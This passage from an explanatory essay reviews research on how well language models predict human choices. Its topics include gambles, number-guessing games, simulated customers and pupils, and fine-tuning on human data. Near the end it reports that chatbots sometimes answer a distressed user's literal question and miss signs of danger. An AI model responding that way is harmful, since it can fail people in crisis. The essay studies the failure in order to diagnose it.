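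The wording of the question may have encouraged these overly rational predictions, although giving the person an age and sex made little difference. The question described a person choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received", so the models didn't have to infer the goal. They wrongly predicted that someone with that goal would do the arithmetic and follow it.

GPT-4o's predictions came closer to real human choices when Liu and colleagues asked it to reason about what a monkey would choose. Its match with human choices rose from about 0.54 to 0.63, while its match with expected value fell from about 0.97 to 0.87. Asking about a monkey seems to have worked like lowering β, by making the model expect more mistakes, some of which happened to be ones that people make. The monkey prompt didn't help when the model answered immediately.

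### Why the same models interpret choices well

The second experiment tested the reverse inference, from choices to preferences. It reused Jern and colleagues' ranking task, which has 47 choices between bags of candy. A language model compared the choices two at a time, for all 1,081 pairs, and the researchers turned its answers into a ranking.

When GPT-4o reasoned first, its ranking correlated with the human one at 0.97, or at 0.87 in the version with electric shocks. Although the model predicted people's gambles only moderately well, it interpreted their choices almost exactly as other people do.

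The two results are compatible because the gambling test compares the model with what people do, while the candy test compares it with what people infer when they watch somebody else. Human observers also tend to overestimate how rational others are, so a model with the same bias will match the observers' inferences and still mispredict the gamblers' choices.

The error is hard to notice because people also expect each other to be too rational. If developers ask people whether a model's predictions look realistic, the judges may approve of predictions that share their mistake. Liu and colleagues suggest training separate models, one to match what people expect of each other and another to match how people behave.

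This explanation has two gaps. The researchers never asked people to predict the 9,831 gambles, so we don't know whether people would have predicted them any better than GPT-4o did. Also, nobody in the candy task makes an obvious mistake. In the maze games described earlier, people could tell which gem a player wanted even after the player had wasted a key, and we can't tell from agreement about candy whether a language model could do the same.

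### Guessing two-thirds of the average

In a well-known game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) describes the usual reasoning. Random guesses would average 50, so a player who expects random guesses picks 33. A player who expects everyone to pick 33 picks 22, and further steps lead to 15 and eventually to 0. Most people stop after one or two steps.

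So 0, the logical end of the chain, is a bad guess against real people. In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) had five language models play in settings copied from earlier human experiments. In one of those experiments, the students' guesses averaged 36.73. A player facing 17 such students should guess about 24, counting the player's own guess in the average. A player who guessed 0 would lose to anyone who picked a number between 1 and 46.

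Multiplying a player's guess by 1.5 gives roughly the group average at which that guess would win, so it estimates what the player expected the others to guess.

| Player | Average guess | Group average it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 36.7 | 55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.7 | 54 |
| GPT-4o | 21.2 | 32 |
| GPT-4o mini | 18.0 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.8 | 27 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 15 |

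The true average was 37. On this reading, the students underestimated each other and four of the models overestimated them. But GPT-4o was off by only about five points, and its typical guess would have beaten the typical student's. Guessing lower than people do is the right response to them, up to a point. The overestimate is clearer in a setting with audiences from game theory conferences, who had averaged 19. The best guess there was 12, and the same four models averaged between 3 and 7.

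The calculation is rough because each model's instructions described it as having the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as its opponents. For some of the guesses, the model may therefore have been imitating a student instead of trying to beat one.

The models did adjust their guesses when told about their opponents' mood. In a three-player version with a target of 0.7 times the average, GPT-4o guessed 22 against people in a neutral mood and 32 against angry people. The higher guess was in the right direction, since angry people do reason less well in this game. But GPT-4o also guessed 31 against sad people, although sadness had made little difference to how people played. It seems to have applied a general rule that upset people reason badly.

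The models were not perfectly rational either. With only two players, the lower number always wins, so a player who guesses 0 can never lose. Yet GPT-4o guessed 24 on average against a single student.

### Tests on newer models

All of those models date from 2024 or earlier and are outdated as of late 2026. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that in recent studies, more capable models moved closer to the game-theoretic solution and further from how real people play. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) similarly found that models that reason before answering are consistently more rational in their own choices.

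But most of the 2026 studies test what a model chooses, not what it expects people to choose. A cautious person can know that a friend likes to gamble. One of the few large tests of prediction is Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart's *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026). Developers first train a *base model* to continue text, then train it further to give answers that people approve of. The researchers compared how well 120 base models and their further-trained versions predicted 10,050 human decisions in multi-round games, such as bargaining over money.

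The base models predicted people better than the models with extra training in 213 of 235 comparisons. The models with extra training still did worse when explicitly asked to predict what a human would do. Shapira and colleagues suggest that the extra training teaches a model how people think one ought to behave, whereas people in a long negotiation bluff and retaliate. For example, someone who has just received three insulting offers may reject a reasonable fourth.

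The result reversed in simpler settings. The further-trained models won about four to one on single-round games and about two to one on lotteries, and they also did better on the first round of longer games. So expecting sensible behaviour helps to predict simple decisions, but it makes predictions worse once earlier rounds have given people a reason to be annoyed. The test used open models such as Qwen, Gemma and Llama, and took each prediction directly from the model's next-word probabilities, with no reasoning. The results therefore don't show how well the leading commercial models predict people when those models reason first.

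### Evidence that models share human biases

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found a more mixed pattern in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. They gave language models classic psychology questions, some about preferences and others about beliefs.

In one preference question, people receive $1,000 and choose between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000 or nothing. Most take the $500. In a second question, they receive $2,000 and choose between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Most gamble, although the possible final amounts are the same as in the first question. More advanced models were more likely to answer such questions as people do. Claude 3 Opus gave human-like answers to four of the six questions, and the older Claude 2 did so for one.

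The belief questions gave the opposite result. Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten right, while Gemini 1.0 Pro got two. People who forecast a partly random series of numbers expect it to be more persistent than it is, and in a related task the larger models mostly avoided that mistake.

The preference results seem to conflict with the gambling study, where GPT-4o matched expected value at 0.93 when it reasoned and chose for itself. One possible reason is that the psychology questions are famous. Textbooks print them with the usual human answer, so a model could repeat that answer without knowing in general how people choose. There were also only six questions. Still, *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) describes consistent human-like biases in models' choices between lotteries, including giving too much weight to small probabilities, so language models do not always choose rationally.

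The belief results may matter more for predicting people who are mistaken. A model that forecasts a series correctly might predict that everyone else will too, though Bini and colleagues tested only the models' own answers.

Language models can also make human-like choices for different reasons than people do. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, choose between standard and premium products. All 12 chose the premium version more often when the situation suggested a treat rather than a routine purchase, on average more than twice as often. People do this too, and according to the theory tested in the paper, they do it because a treat makes them care more about quality and less about price. The models shifted in both ways in only 26% of cases. If their choices have different causes, they could easily stop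 resembling ours in a situation nobody has tested.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) found something similar in a game about racing to develop AI. The opponent's last move was by far the best predictor of whether a person would take the unsafe option. The same was true of Claude Sonnet 5, but Gemini 3 Flash responded mainly to the level of risk.

### Simulated customers

Developers often test a customer-service agent by having a second language model play the customer. The second model gets a written goal, such as changing a flight, and pursues it in conversation, so it is close to being literally a goal-directed model of a customer.

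Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulated customers with 451 people. The people had the same 165 airline and shopping tasks and dealt with the same agent, which ran on GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Most of the general-purpose models they tried as customers made the agent look more successful than it was with people.

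The simulated customers were easier to help. They tended to give their full name, email address and order number at the start, whereas a real customer might just say they wanted to return something. They also wrote differently, as this comparison with GPT-4o shows.

| Share of messages | People | GPT-4o as customer |
|---|---|---|
| Very short | 29% | 1% |
| Polite | 15% | 49% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7% | 15% |
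| Changing approach | 8% | 19% |

When a conversation went badly, people were more likely to complain or blame the agent, while simulated customers were more likely to politely suggest trying something else. If developers tune an agent on simulated customers, it could end up like the self-play cooks in *Overcooked*, very good at working with the partners it trained with but worse at working with real people.

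The 14-point gap is based on an automatic check, which counted a conversation as a success if the final state of the company's database matched an expected result. The human customers thought 67% of the conversations that passed the check had succeeded, and 71% of those that failed it. So the check had almost nothing to do with whether customers felt helped. The experiment is good evidence that simulated customers change an agent's test score, but it doesn't show how many more real customers would be unhappy.

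Real customers may be harder still. The people in the study were paid to play a role and had their goal written in front of them, so they couldn't forget why they had called or change their minds halfway through.

Zhou and colleagues tried to make a simulated customer more realistic by telling the model to behave more like a person, with instructions based on what they had learned about real customers. On 50 tasks, some features of the customer's behaviour moved closer to people's, but its overall realism score fell from 71 to 65 out of 100.

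### Simulated schoolchildren

A reading test measures more clearly how far a model overestimates someone, because each question has a right answer. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) used nearly 72,000 answers from 2,359 Norwegian pupils, most of them between 8 and 11 years old. They asked language models to answer as a typical 10- or 11-year-old would, telling them that the pupil might not always be right.

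In the half of the data that the researchers used for comparison, pupils got 68.7% of the questions right. When playing a pupil, GPT-5.4 got 97.4% right and Gemini 3.7 Flash got 98.5%. The researchers call this "superhuman bias". Random guessing gave a spread of scores closer to the pupils' than any of the six models did. These are recent models, so the problem has persisted as models have improved.

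Balog and Bakken had more success when they limited what the model could remember. The model first read the text and wrote down at most four facts. The software then removed the text, so the model had to answer from those facts alone. The gap between simulated and real average scores shrank from 28.5 percentage points to 3.1 with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and from 28.7 to 12.9 with GPT-5.4.

The memory-limited Flash-Lite failed about as often as a real child, but mostly on different questions. Two separate groups of real pupils largely agreed on which questions were hard, with a correlation of 0.90. The correlation between the pupils and the memory-limited model was only 0.30, hardly better than without the limit. Keeping four facts at random worked about as well as letting the model choose the important ones.

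In another version, the model was given the question first and then picked out two relevant facts, as a child might when scanning for an answer. That raised the correlation to 0.45 but left the scores far too high. A further version turned correct answers into wrong ones at random until the average matched, but the correlation fell to nearly zero. Like lowering β, this adds the right number of mistakes without accounting for where people make them.

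A simulator like this might still help a teacher estimate how a class will do overall. It would be much less useful for predicting which question will confuse the students, which is probably what the teacher most wants to know.

### Training on what people actually chose

Language models don't have to expect people to be too rational. Binz and Schulz had already fine-tuned one (trained an existing model further) on the gambling data that Liu and colleagues used, and it predicted people's choices about as well as specialised models did. Binz and colleagues (2025) then built Centaur by fine-tuning a language model on people's choices in a wide range of psychology experiments. It predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data better than existing psychological models did.

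Centaur is the strongest evidence that language models can represent human error. Along with the success of base models in long negotiations, it suggests that models overestimate people's rationality largely because of how developers train and question them, and that developers can correct this where they have records of what people did.

Records from psychology experiments leave out much of human behavior. An experiment usually offers a short list of options to someone who has agreed to pay attention, so it includes few people who are drunk, exhausted or doing something the researcher didn't think of. Fine-tuning also doesn't always carry over to new settings. Zhou and colleagues tested four models that other researchers had fine-tuned to imitate users or human conversation, and all four played customers less realistically than the best general-purpose models. This may be partly because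 the four models were small, as they often had trouble following the role.

### People in crisis

Misjudging someone in crisis can be dangerous. Moore and colleagues (2025) found that chatbots sometimes answered a distressed user's literal question and missed the signs of danger in the rest of the message.

We can read this failure as a mistaken assumption about the user's goal. Most people who ask for information want it for an ordinary reason, and a chatbot that assumes that reason will provide the information. On this reading, the failure resembles the café missing from the walker's list, because the system picks the most familiar goal that fits the question and ignores how poorly that goal fits everything else.

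That is an interpretation, because the finding covers only the chatbots' replies, and several faults could produce the same reply. A chatbot might fail to connect the question with the distress. Or it might recognise the distress and answer anyway, because its training rewarded direct answers. Researchers could begin to separate these faults by giving the chatbot the same message and asking how the writer seems to be feeling. If it identifies the danger, its model of the person is accurate and the fault lies in how it chooses a reply.

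As with the woman reading her phone at the kerb, a modest chance that someone is in danger is reason enough for a chatbot to take care. It should ask how the person is and point them towards help before dealing with the question. Some people who were never at risk will find this annoying, but that matters less than failing someone who is in danger.

Developers will need real conversations, or people trained to portray distress, to check whether their chatbots do this. Simulated users as patient and polite as those in the customer-service tests would seldom trigger the failure.
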